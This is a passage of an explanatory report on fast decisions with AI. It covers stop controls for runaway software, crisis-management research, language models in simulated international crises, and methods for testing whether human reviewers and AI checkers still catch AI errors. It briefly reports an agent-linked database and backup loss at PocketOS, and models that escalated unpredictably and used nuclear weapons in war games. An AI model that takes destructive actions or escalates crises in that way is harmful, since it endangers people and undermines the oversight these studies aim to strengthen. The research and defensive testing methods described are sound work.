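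| Person with authority to stop | Senior management, for every shift | Lost business, and blame that makes the next person hesitate | The person is absent, or waits for a diagnosis |

Hard limits should come first, because they work even against errors that nobody has imagined. The best ones rely on simple quantities. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in. Such a control would have shown millions going out for 212 received. The valve firm, which spends $60,000 on its busiest normal day, could stop its software if it places more than three identical orders in an hour or spends more than $100,000 in a day. A limit that staff have to raise every week is too low. Restricting an AI agent's access is also a hard limit, so an agent that works on test data should have no means of reaching live data.

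A firm should test its rollback procedure before depending on it. Knight's technicians reverted to code that was more dangerous than the version they removed, and PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. The firm should restore an old version on a separate system, run some ordinary orders through it, and keep at least one backup that the software cannot delete.

The person with authority to stop the system needs a written threshold and permission to act before anyone knows the cause. At the valve firm, the duty manager could switch off automatic purchasing whenever spending reaches twice its usual hourly rate, and buyers would place urgent orders by phone until it was safe to restart. Stopping does not undo what has already happened, so Knight would still have had to sell its unwanted shares. In some places, such as hospitals, an abrupt stop could hurt someone, so staff need a manual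 way to carry on.

The firm can measure how long it takes to stop a runaway order by starting one in a test copy of the software on an ordinary afternoon, without telling the duty manager when. If the last order stops after 25 minutes and the firm can tolerate only five, it needs an automatic limit.

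## Making decisions in a crisis

A stop control can halt a runaway program, but people may then have to decide what to do next with little time and poor information. Suppose a valve bursts on one of the firm's production lines and injures a worker. Another 400 valves of the same model are in use on other lines, and nobody knows whether the fault affects one valve, one batch or all of them.

### What counts as a crisis

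Crisis management scholars call a situation a crisis when it combines threat, urgency and uncertainty. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) uses a definition in which something fundamental is in danger and people must make vital decisions quickly, without knowing enough about the causes or consequences. The burst valve meets all three conditions. Engineers cannot follow a drill because they do not know the cause, and the firm cannot investigate at its usual pace because the other valves might fail within a year.

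Whether people see a crisis depends partly on what they believe, and their belief that there is one can grow faster than the danger. *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands* (Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers, 2024) reports that Dutch newspapers used the words "crisis" and "policy" together more often from 2006 onwards, although explosions, accidents and attacks had not become notably more common. Boin and colleagues point out that leaders who want more power may be quicker to call something a crisis. A manager who wants to skip a review has a similar incentive to call a situation a crisis.

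### Threat rigidity

*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that individuals, groups and organisations respond to a serious threat in the same two ways. They take in less information, from fewer sources, and they concentrate control in fewer people at a higher level. Both changes make them more likely to fall back on the response they have practised most. At the valve firm, the managing director might take over every decision, consult two trusted colleagues and order the usual repair.

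The theory predicts this mainly when a group blames an outside threat and expects to overcome it. The members then unite behind their leader and ignore unusual ideas. If they blame their own failings or expect to lose, the theory predicts that they will become more divided and more willing to challenge the leader. Rigidity can also be useful. The usual repair works if the new fault resembles an old one, but it makes things worse if past experience no longer applies.

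The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Staw and his co-authors reviewed existing research, and most of their evidence on individuals came from the 1940s and 1950s. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the next four decades of work and concluded that researchers had often strayed from the theory's core arguments and still needed to establish when it applies.

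*The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports a contrary result from an experiment with 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member without power. People were more likely to name the expert as the most influential member when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. The teams tended to reach the right answer in either case. Members of temporary teams have no careers or budgets to protect, so the result may not apply to a real firm.

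### Does a crisis always centralise decisions?

The political scientists Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin questioned this in a 1993 article, which Boin (2008) reprints in *Crisis Management*. Earlier research had concentrated on presidents and monarchs in international crises, where a small group at the top usually made the decisions. The three found many other patterns of decision-making in disasters, riots and accidents.

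After an explosion aboard the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, flight managers on the ground still hoped for a moon landing at first. The astronauts had felt the jolt and understood the damage sooner. Ground control gradually gave them a larger part in working out how to get home. In the Netherlands in 1975, ministers were already handling a train hijacking when a second group took hostages in Amsterdam. The ministers let the city's mayor play a leading role, although official plans called for national control.

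Strict central command can also leave people unable to act. Before the 1985 European Cup final at the Heizel stadium in Brussels, fighting between supporters grew for about 25 minutes and ended in a panic that killed 39 people. Police officers in that part of the stadium saw how serious it was becoming, but they had only vague orders, could not reach their commander, and had no permission to contact anyone higher up.

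't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin proposed that the response to a crisis depends on how much time people think they have and how the organisation worked beforehand. The table shows what they expected when time is very short. They offered these ideas as hypotheses for others to test.

| Organisation before the crisis | Leaders | Front-line staff |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid hierarchy | Centralise further | Freeze |
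| Flexible structure | Delegate informally, or leave the problem to others | Improvise |

Improvising does not always help. Operators at Three Mile Island and at the Bhopal chemical plant improvised without reducing the danger, and police officers who lose contact with their commanders during a riot sometimes use excessive force. Boin and colleagues conclude that delegating decisions usually makes a response more resilient, but that central officials should step in when the organisations involved clash or local staff cannot cope.

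*Why do firms centralise their strategic decision-making during crisis?* (Bakonyi, 2018) starts from the observation that firms are more likely to centralise during economic downturns, even though decentralisation brings more benefit in the long run. AI could strengthen this tendency. A director who can see a live summary of every production line may feel able to run them all, but the summary will leave out anything supervisors have not yet entered.

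### Mann Gulch

People who are free to act still need a shared idea of what is happening. On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote areas) landed near a fire at Mann Gulch in Montana and joined a forest ranger. Within two hours, 13 of the 16 were dead or dying. Weick used the case in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) to ask why a trained crew stopped working as a team.

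The crew expected what they called a 10:00 fire, one they could surround by ten the next morning. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped to eat with the ranger, and one of the men took photographs, which seemed to confirm this. Meanwhile Dodge's deputy, who normally walked at the back and repeated orders, led the others towards the river. Nobody took his place at the back, and the line stretched out. Their only radio had broken in the drop.

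Shortly after Dodge returned to the front, he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. It was soon moving at 610 feet a minute, fast enough to cover that distance in about a minute. He turned the men uphill and told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of them and called them to lie down with him in the ashes, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. None of them did. Dodge survived there, and two men who had stayed together escaped through a gap in the ridge.

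Dodge's decision was sound, but it made no sense to the others. Weick uses "sensemaking" to mean the way people work out together what is going on, and he argues that the crew lost this at the same time as their roles. Once they had dropped their tools and scattered, they no longer saw themselves as a crew under a foreman, and an order to walk towards a fire sounded mad. The valve firm's night shift might react the same way if software told them to open a valve that every drill had taught them to close.

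Weick inferred what the crew were thinking from a book by Norman Maclean, who began collecting documents 27 years after the fire and could interview only two survivors. The men had apparently never heard of an escape fire and had seconds to judge one, which may be a simpler explanation for much of what happened. Both explanations lead to similar advice. People should practise unusual measures beforehand, learn one another's roles well enough to fill a gap, and keep telling one another what they see, unlike the Mann Gulch crew, who had hardly spoken all afternoon.

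### How emergency services combine speed with order

Fire services now use a system designed for such conditions, called incident command. It began in the 1970s as a way to fight forest fires, and the US government later required it at all levels of government, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*. One incident commander sets the goals. Separate sections handle operations, planning, logistics and finance, and each person reports to one supervisor. Small incidents need only a few of these roles, and the commander adds others as the incident grows.

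Command can change hands without confusion. The first qualified officer to arrive takes charge. A more senior officer may take over after a briefing, or leave the first officer in command because that person knows the incident better. Specialists can direct the work they understand best, such as containing a chemical leak, while everyone still knows who has overall command. A safety officer can stop dangerous work without asking the commander first.

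Emergency responders reassess their plans at set times. On a large incident, the planning section writes a new plan for each period, often 12 or 24 hours, while the operations section carries out the current one. At building fires, many dispatchers tell the commander at regular intervals how long crews have been inside. The commander then checks where everyone is and whether the plan is working. If it isn't, the commander can pull the crews out, count them and start a new plan.

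The valve firm could adopt the system's main features in a one-page document stating who takes charge on each shift, how that person hands over, and when they next review the plan. It would need to practise, because people under pressure may abandon roles they have only read about. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that the habits of high-reliability organisations and airline crew training can make responses less rigid. The system is harder to use among organisations that have never worked together and have no common superior, because a command from one may only annoy the others.

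### Days of argument over Cuba

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. A group of advisers argued in private for the next six days, and on 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade. Many advisers at first favoured an air strike. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara initially doubted that the missiles changed much, since a missile from Cuba would do the same harm as one from the Soviet Union. Kennedy missed some of the meetings, which let the others speak more freely.

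The delay changed the choice from an air strike to a blockade. Air Force commanders admitted that a strike might not destroy every missile, and a blockade gave the Soviet leaders time to respond. Kennedy could also tighten or lift a blockade, but he could not undo an air strike. The Americans did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

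Kennedy had this time because the Soviet government did not know he had found the sites, and because the missiles were not all ready. He protected it by asking newspapers to hold back the story. The secrecy also kept out experts who might have corrected the group's assumptions. One success does not prove that longer deliberation prevents war.

Even so, people far from the meetings nearly took the decision away from the leaders. Local Soviet commanders shot down an American spy plane over Cuba on 27 October. 't Hart and colleagues cite this as an example of improvisation under time pressure that affected the whole crisis. McNamara also clashed with naval commanders over how to run the blockade. Leaders who take days to decide on strategy still need to control what people in the field can do at short notice.

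### Minutes to judge a nuclear alarm

Officers who receive a missile warning cannot argue for six days. Three times in four years, staff had minutes to decide whether an attack had begun:

- On 9 November 1979, US screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off while staff checked the satellites and radars directly. These showed no missiles.
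- On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made US displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers made no sense and the sensors had detected nothing.
- On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

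The officers could judge quickly because they had a second source to consult and knew what a real attack should look like. The American crews could also reverse their preparations for a response by switching off the bombers' engines.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the second source matters. Let a be the chance of a real attack on a given night, and f the chance of a false alarm on a night without one. If the system always detects a real attack, then:

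Chance that an alarm is real = a ÷ (a + (1 − a)f)

If the chance of an attack in a given month is one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. Suppose a separate radar would detect 95 per cent of attacks and never gives false alarms. If it shows nothing, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. In a tense month, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, the first alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and the silent radar lowers this only to about 5 per cent. The same evidence is much less reassuring when people already consider an attack more likely, as Petrov's superiors might have in the autumn of 1983.

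The sum assumes that the two systems fail independently. Software that merged all the sensor readings into one verdict might be faster, but it could hide the disagreement that exposed these errors. Petrov later said he had been only about half sure. Three correct judgments do not show that such a system is safe, and a serious mistake would have left nobody to study it.

### AI in emergency medicine

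For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians in June and July 2025 about their work and how AI might help. Nineteen described information getting distorted as it passed from the caller through the dispatcher to the ambulance crew. One had answered calls about abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. An AI system that based its advice to the crew on the dispatcher's notes would start from the same error.

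Nine of the 25 participants said that under pressure people fall back on their training, and some described tunnel vision that makes them miss other signs. This agrees with an earlier simulation cited by Hou and colleagues, in which stressed paramedics still completed well-rehearsed checklists but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. A crew under that kind of stress has little attention to spare for a screen. Fifteen participants feared that AI would add to their mental load or interrupt them, and 19 worried about its accuracy.

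They still thought AI could be useful for transcribing speech, recording when they gave each drug, checking doses and reminding them of forgotten steps. Hou and colleagues suggest that AI should collect data silently during the most urgent calls and offer advice only when the crew has time for it. They also want its main functions to work offline.

The interviews show what clinicians expect, which may differ from what would happen. Nobody observed them at work, and most of the AI they discussed was hypothetical. Today's models are also much better than those they knew in mid-2025. Greater accuracy would address some of their concerns, but a crew treating a patient would still have limited attention to give the AI.

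### Language models in simulated international crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models each play eight imaginary nations. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever gave way completely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is the result most relevant to decision speed.

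In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed in their choices but differed on particular actions. However, when a model simulated a discussion among several advisers, the advisers maintained what the paper calls a "farcical harmony", so a leader could not use such a discussion as a substitute for real dissent.

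Researchers can run simulations like these many times, changing a single detail of the crisis, such as the deadline. This can reveal a tendency that a developer should correct before anyone relies on the model. But the simulations cannot show how likely a real war is, because the researchers choose the scenario and the available actions, nobody suffers the consequences, and a model may recognise that it is in a game. Results from one model may not hold for its successor. Above all, most of these games test models acting alone, while in a government people would more likely make the decisions with a model's advice.

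A firm can easily use the same method to test its own AI. It could present the burst valve scenario twenty times with a one-hour deadline and twenty times without one, then check whether the advice is more drastic with the deadline. If it is, the firm should tell staff before an emergency happens.

### A procedure for the first hours

The person in charge should first ask whether the deadline is real. After a valve bursts, for example, another could burst at any moment, so the danger to people near the lines is urgent. A journalist's request for a statement by five o'clock is not urgent, and a countdown on a screen may only show when a supplier's quote expires. A phone call can sometimes extend a deadline by a day.

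If the danger is real, the firm should first take steps it can reverse, such as clearing people from the area and stopping the lines that use the valve. It should not yet scrap all 400 valves or publicly accuse the supplier. But some chemical processes become dangerous when they halt suddenly, so engineers should decide in advance which lines can stop and how.

The firm should then separate the fast work from the slower decisions. The shift supervisor runs the shutdown and doesn't need the director's approval for each step. In another room, three or four people consider whether to replace every valve and whom to tell. AI can search the maintenance records for valves from the same batch and keep a log of events for both groups. The second group needs a direct line to someone on the factory floor, so that a warning doesn't get stuck as it did at Heizel. It should also ask each member early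 on if they have doubts, since groups become less patient with dissenters as a deadline approaches.

Before the groups separate, they should fix the time of the next review:

Latest time for the review = time when the harm becomes irreversible − time to decide − time to carry out a change

Suppose the shutdown leaves a tank filling, and it will overflow at six. If draining it takes 40 minutes and the group needs 20 minutes to decide, the review must start by five. Until then, people dealing with many familiar problems at once should generally keep to the plan, because stopping to rethink it would let the backlog grow. They should call an earlier review if they see something that doesn't fit the explanation behind the plan, such as a leak from a valve of a different model. At five, the group should first discuss whatever no longer fits that explanation, then set the time of the next review.

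## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

All these safeguards depend on someone noticing that a decision is wrong, and many organisations rely on a person's approval for that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But an approval proves only that someone had the chance to object. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing that cited nonexistent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on those cases in an order that an appeal court later threw out.

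### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject. A low rate may mean that the AI is nearly always right, or that reviewers have stopped looking. If they never reject a correct recommendation, then:

Override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

The override rate alone does not show how well reviewers catch errors. If the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 70 per cent of its errors, they override 1.4 per cent of its recommendations. They would override the same share if the AI were wrong 14 per cent of the time and they caught 10 per cent of its errors. After review, 0.6 per cent of decisions are wrong in the first case and 12.6 per cent in the second. Setting a minimum override rate would not help, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

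Overrides also don't reveal which options the AI removed before the reviewer saw the list. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader notes that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. If the AI leaves the best valve supplier off a shortlist of three, the head of purchasing can approve or reject only those three. The firm should therefore log which suppliers the AI ranked and filtered out, as well as who signed.

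### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. People missed a far larger share of the targets when these were rare. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment in 2007 with 20 young adults, half of whom could press a key to correct their previous answer.

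| Images containing a target | Missed in 2005 | Missed in 2007 | Missed in 2007 when people could correct themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% (2005) or 2% (2007) | 30% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses in Fleck and Mitroff's 2007 study were hasty key presses by people who realised a moment later that they had seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained missed cancers, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and have time to think. An office can hold each approval for a few minutes before it takes effect, so that reviewers can correct hasty ones.

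A test in a working hospital suggests that radiologists miss some cancers because cancers are rare in screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 per cent of the scans they read during that period showed cancer, and they missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a laboratory session where half showed cancer, and missed only 12 per cent. The two settings differed in other ways too, but radiologists would presumably take more care over scans they believed came from real patients, which should have reduced misses in the hospital.

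*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably decline. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Effects tended to be larger in small studies, a sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

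The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. If purchasing software shows a green tick after every correct approval, it might therefore make reviewers less likely to question the next file.

Boredom may be a large part of why reviewers miss rare errors. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss rare targets. The study relied on people's own reports, but shorter review sessions mixed with other work would be an easy remedy to try.

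The rarity of each type of error also affects how often reviewers miss it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game whose players found 92 per cent of the banned items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who is good at spotting expired certificates may still miss a forged one if forgeries are rare.

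### Errors in AI-written documents

Nearly all of this research uses images. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue in *Normal blindness* that people miss typos for the same reasons they miss targets in a search. That is plausible, but it does not predict how many errors someone would catch in a supplier file.

The best recent evidence on documents comes from an experiment Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages using AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal properly with the errors. They sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 per cent of the doctors considered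 the drafts safe. More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so people can miss most errors even when they are common.

No real patient was waiting for these replies, so doctors may be warier in practice. In live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, doctors used few of the AI's drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. However, an edited draft can still contain the error.

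Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, although omissions ought to be harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that nothing in a draft points to what is missing, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. The doctors may have found omissions no harder to catch because they already knew what a short reply to a patient should contain. The head of purchasing lacks that advantage if the AI leaves out a leak report she has never heard of.

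### How a better AI can let more errors through

The number of errors that get past review depends on three things:

Escaped errors = decisions × AI's error rate × (1 − share caught)

The figures below are invented. The AI becomes four times as accurate, but the firm uses it for ten times as many decisions. Reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors because errors are rarer and there is less time to check each file.

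| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| AI's error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors | 100 | 250 |
| Share caught | 70% | 50% |
| Errors that escape | 30 | 125 |

Most of the increase comes from volume. If reviewers still caught 70 per cent of errors, 75 would escape. To keep the number at 30, they would have to catch 88 per cent.

The chance that any one decision goes out wrong has nevertheless fallen from 0.6 to 0.25 per cent. If people used to make the other 45,000 decisions themselves and got 1 per cent of them wrong, the firm is much better off. It is worse off if those decisions are orders that nobody needed, or if it cannot absorb 125 bad decisions a month.

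A reviewer's catch rate can sensibly fall as the AI becomes more accurate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) balances checking time against the harm from escaped errors, much like the earlier model of how long to check a draft. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and an escaped error does as much harm as losing 600 minutes, the reviewer should stop when the share of drafts that still contain an error falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent. That means catching about 92 per cent of errors when the AI gets one draft in 10 wrong, and 58 per cent when it gets one in 50 wrong. Until the AI errs in fewer than 0.85 per cent of drafts, making it more accurate saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the number of bad drafts that get through.

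This works only if the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. With the same figures, if the AI errs in more than about one draft in twelve, a reviewer who overestimates its reliability tenfold wastes 33.5 minutes a draft, including time lost to missed errors, while one who underestimates it tenfold wastes 7. The model leaves out boredom and haste, so real reviewers probably miss more errors than it predicts.

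### Planting known errors

The most direct way for a firm to measure the catch rate is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work that reviewers check. Many countries require this in airport baggage screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain.

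Planted errors may also keep people alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a rare letter, and the students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 extra searches with feedback. In the version closest to airport practice, most or all of these extra searches contained a target. But in a further experiment with two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra searches contained that letter. A firm that plants only expired certificates may train its reviewers to look for little else.

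Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier series of experiments tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms, which barely rose in Becker's experiment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Planted errors are therefore more useful for measuring the catch rate than for raising it.

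The valve firm could plant 50 of its own past errors across a month's 5,000 files. They should include wrong prices, outdated certificates, missing test reports and cases where the AI left a better supplier off the list. The firm should keep planting errors, because a catch rate measured while reviewers expect them may not last after the planting stops.

### Reading the result

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of the 50. The estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, but chance alone could have moved it a good way. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

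[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 67 to 89 per cent. If they catch 35 of 50 the next month, a manager should not yet conclude that they have become careless, because a difference at least that large would occur about one time in four even if nothing had changed. If they catch 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent.

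The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors escaped:

Escaped errors ≈ real errors caught × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate

If reviewers caught 120 real errors that month, they missed about 30, though the range of 67 to 89 per cent allows for anywhere from 15 to 59. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, reviewers probably missed more than 30.

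A firm that wants to stop checking some files needs much more evidence. After k thorough audits that find no error, it can be 95 per cent confident that the AI's error rate is below about 3 ÷ k. To show that the rate is under Lijo's 0.85 per cent, it needs 352 clean audits in a row, which would take about 235 hours at forty minutes each. The firm would need fresh audits for a new version of the AI or a new kind of purchase.

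### How tests go wrong

Reviewers can catch more planted errors without checking any better. Someone who rejects half of all files at random will catch about half of the planted errors, so the firm should report false alarms next to the catch rate. Staff may also notice that planted files arrive on the first Monday of the month or come from unfamiliar suppliers, and warn one another. Managers can inflate the catch rate too, by planting easy errors before an audit.

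It helps if someone outside the reviewing team chooses which errors to plant and varies the timing. The firm should tell staff that it plants errors, but not when. It should avoid tying bonuses to the score, since that gives reviewers a reason to learn what the tests look like.

The planted errors must not cause harm. Evans and colleagues gave their test mammograms fictitious names and identity numbers, and blocked official reports on them. The radiologists had consented to the study, and anyone who tried to file an abnormal finding learned that the case was a test. In the valve firm, each planted file should carry a hidden mark that makes the ordering software refuse it, even if every reviewer approves it. Two people should hold the list of planted files, so that one can always remove them.

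Planted errors should never go into a shared database, where another department might rely on them. In November 1979, training data got into the live American missile warning system and caused a false alarm. The firm should also suspend testing in an emergency.

### Second reviews, near misses and objections

Planted errors show how people handle mistakes that somebody thought of. To learn about the others, the firm can have a second person review a sample of real files without seeing the first verdict or the AI's recommendation, which might otherwise anchor the second judgment. If the two reviewers miss errors independently, then:

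Estimated total errors = errors the first found × errors the second found ÷ errors both found

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 24 of these were found by both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. Together they found 46, so both missed about four. The first reviewer caught 24 of the second's 30, a catch rate of 80 per cent.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that this can happen when reviewers all get used to seeing few errors, and that adding more reviewers may not help.

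Second reviews also take more work as the AI improves, because errors become rarer. Finding 50 errors requires reviewing 2,500 files if the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and 10,000 if it is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. A smaller sample can still show which errors matter most. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

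A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm, often by luck. If a warehouse worker sees that a delivered valve is the wrong size, the report should list the reviews that missed the error. People will report more near misses if doing so is safe. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. The number of reports may rise because people are making more errors or because they are reporting more honestly, so the firm should study what the reports describe and not set a target for the number.

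The firm also needs to know whether managers act on the errors reviewers notice. If reviewers spot 80 per cent of planted errors but managers act on only three-quarters of their objections, the firm stops 60 per cent. A planted error should therefore count as caught only if the order would not have gone out. For real objections, the firm should log what the reviewer disputed, who answered, whether the decision changed and, months later, who was right.

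### Loss of skill

Reviewers may get worse at checking because the AI now does the work that taught them how. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors' rate of finding at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study did not assign patients at random, and the clinics were also doing more colonoscopies in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall.

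Newcomers who work with AI may never learn to catch errors. In an experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers a task that used an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure what people would learn over months.

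Reviewers need to be able to assess a file themselves to judge the AI's work. The valve firm can test whether they are losing this skill with a quarterly drill, in which each reviewer assesses, without AI, ten old files with known outcomes. The firm then compares the results with those from before it had AI. Ten files are too few to judge one person, so it should pool the whole team's scores. If the pooled scores fall, reviewers should do some of their ordinary files without AI, and new buyers should learn to write a file themselves before they approve the AI's.

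### AI that checks AI

An AI checker can read all 50,000 files without getting bored. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested one on published AI research papers. The checker found 60 per cent of 90 mistakes that researchers had planted. In 60 other papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, of which people confirmed 263 (83 per cent). Newer models would probably do better.

How much a checker adds to human review depends on whether it catches the errors that people miss:

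Errors that escape both = errors people miss × (1 − checker's catch rate on those errors)

In the earlier example, reviewers missed 125 errors. If a checker catches 60 per cent of these, 50 remain. If it mainly catches errors that reviewers already find, and only 10 per cent of those they miss, about 112 remain. The firm cannot tell from the checker's overall score which case applies, so it should test the checker on planted errors that reviewers missed.

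A checker may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the draft. If both misread the same kind of certificate, the checker will confirm the mistake. Omissions are a particular weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models judging clinical notes were poor at noticing what the notes left out. The researchers changed what the model checked, how it answered, how many votes it had and how the instructions were worded, and even had software rewrite the instructions, but the model never became reliable enough to judge a single note. Using a model from another maker may help, but giving the checker different evidence is likely to help more. The valve firm's checker should work from the original certificates and maintenance records, and list what a complete file would contain before reading the draft.

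Information about a draft's author also affects how well a reviewer checks it. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafting AI's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, it let none through. The experiment used one model with explicit costs for checking, so others may behave differently, but there is no good reason to tell a checker that the draft is probably fine.

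People should still look at some of the files the checker passes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food-aid payments, in which AI flagged possible errors for people to correct. When the AI's chance of flagging a detectable error fell from 100 to 60 per cent, the number of jurisdictions that met their error target fell from 21 to 17. When people also reviewed unflagged cases in the ordinary way, the same drop in detection reduced that number only from 27 to 25.

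In the combined system, flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards, so if the person who handled a flag failed to correct the error, nobody looked at the case again. The valve firm should therefore include some flagged files in its blind second reviews. It should also plant a few errors that it knows the checker misses, to find out whether reviewers still read a file after the checker has passed it.

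## How AI laboratories decide on research and release at speed

AI companies have to catch errors in work that their own models increasingly do. AI has written most of the code for Anthropic's coding agent. In research, OpenAI put 10,000 AI agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a well-known question about the equations of fluid flow, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If each agent took one action a minute and a person could read ten a minute, keeping up would take 1,000 people. Workers' estimates of how much time AI saves them are too unreliable to show how much faster research goes.

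### How long companies test a model

New models can follow one another quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

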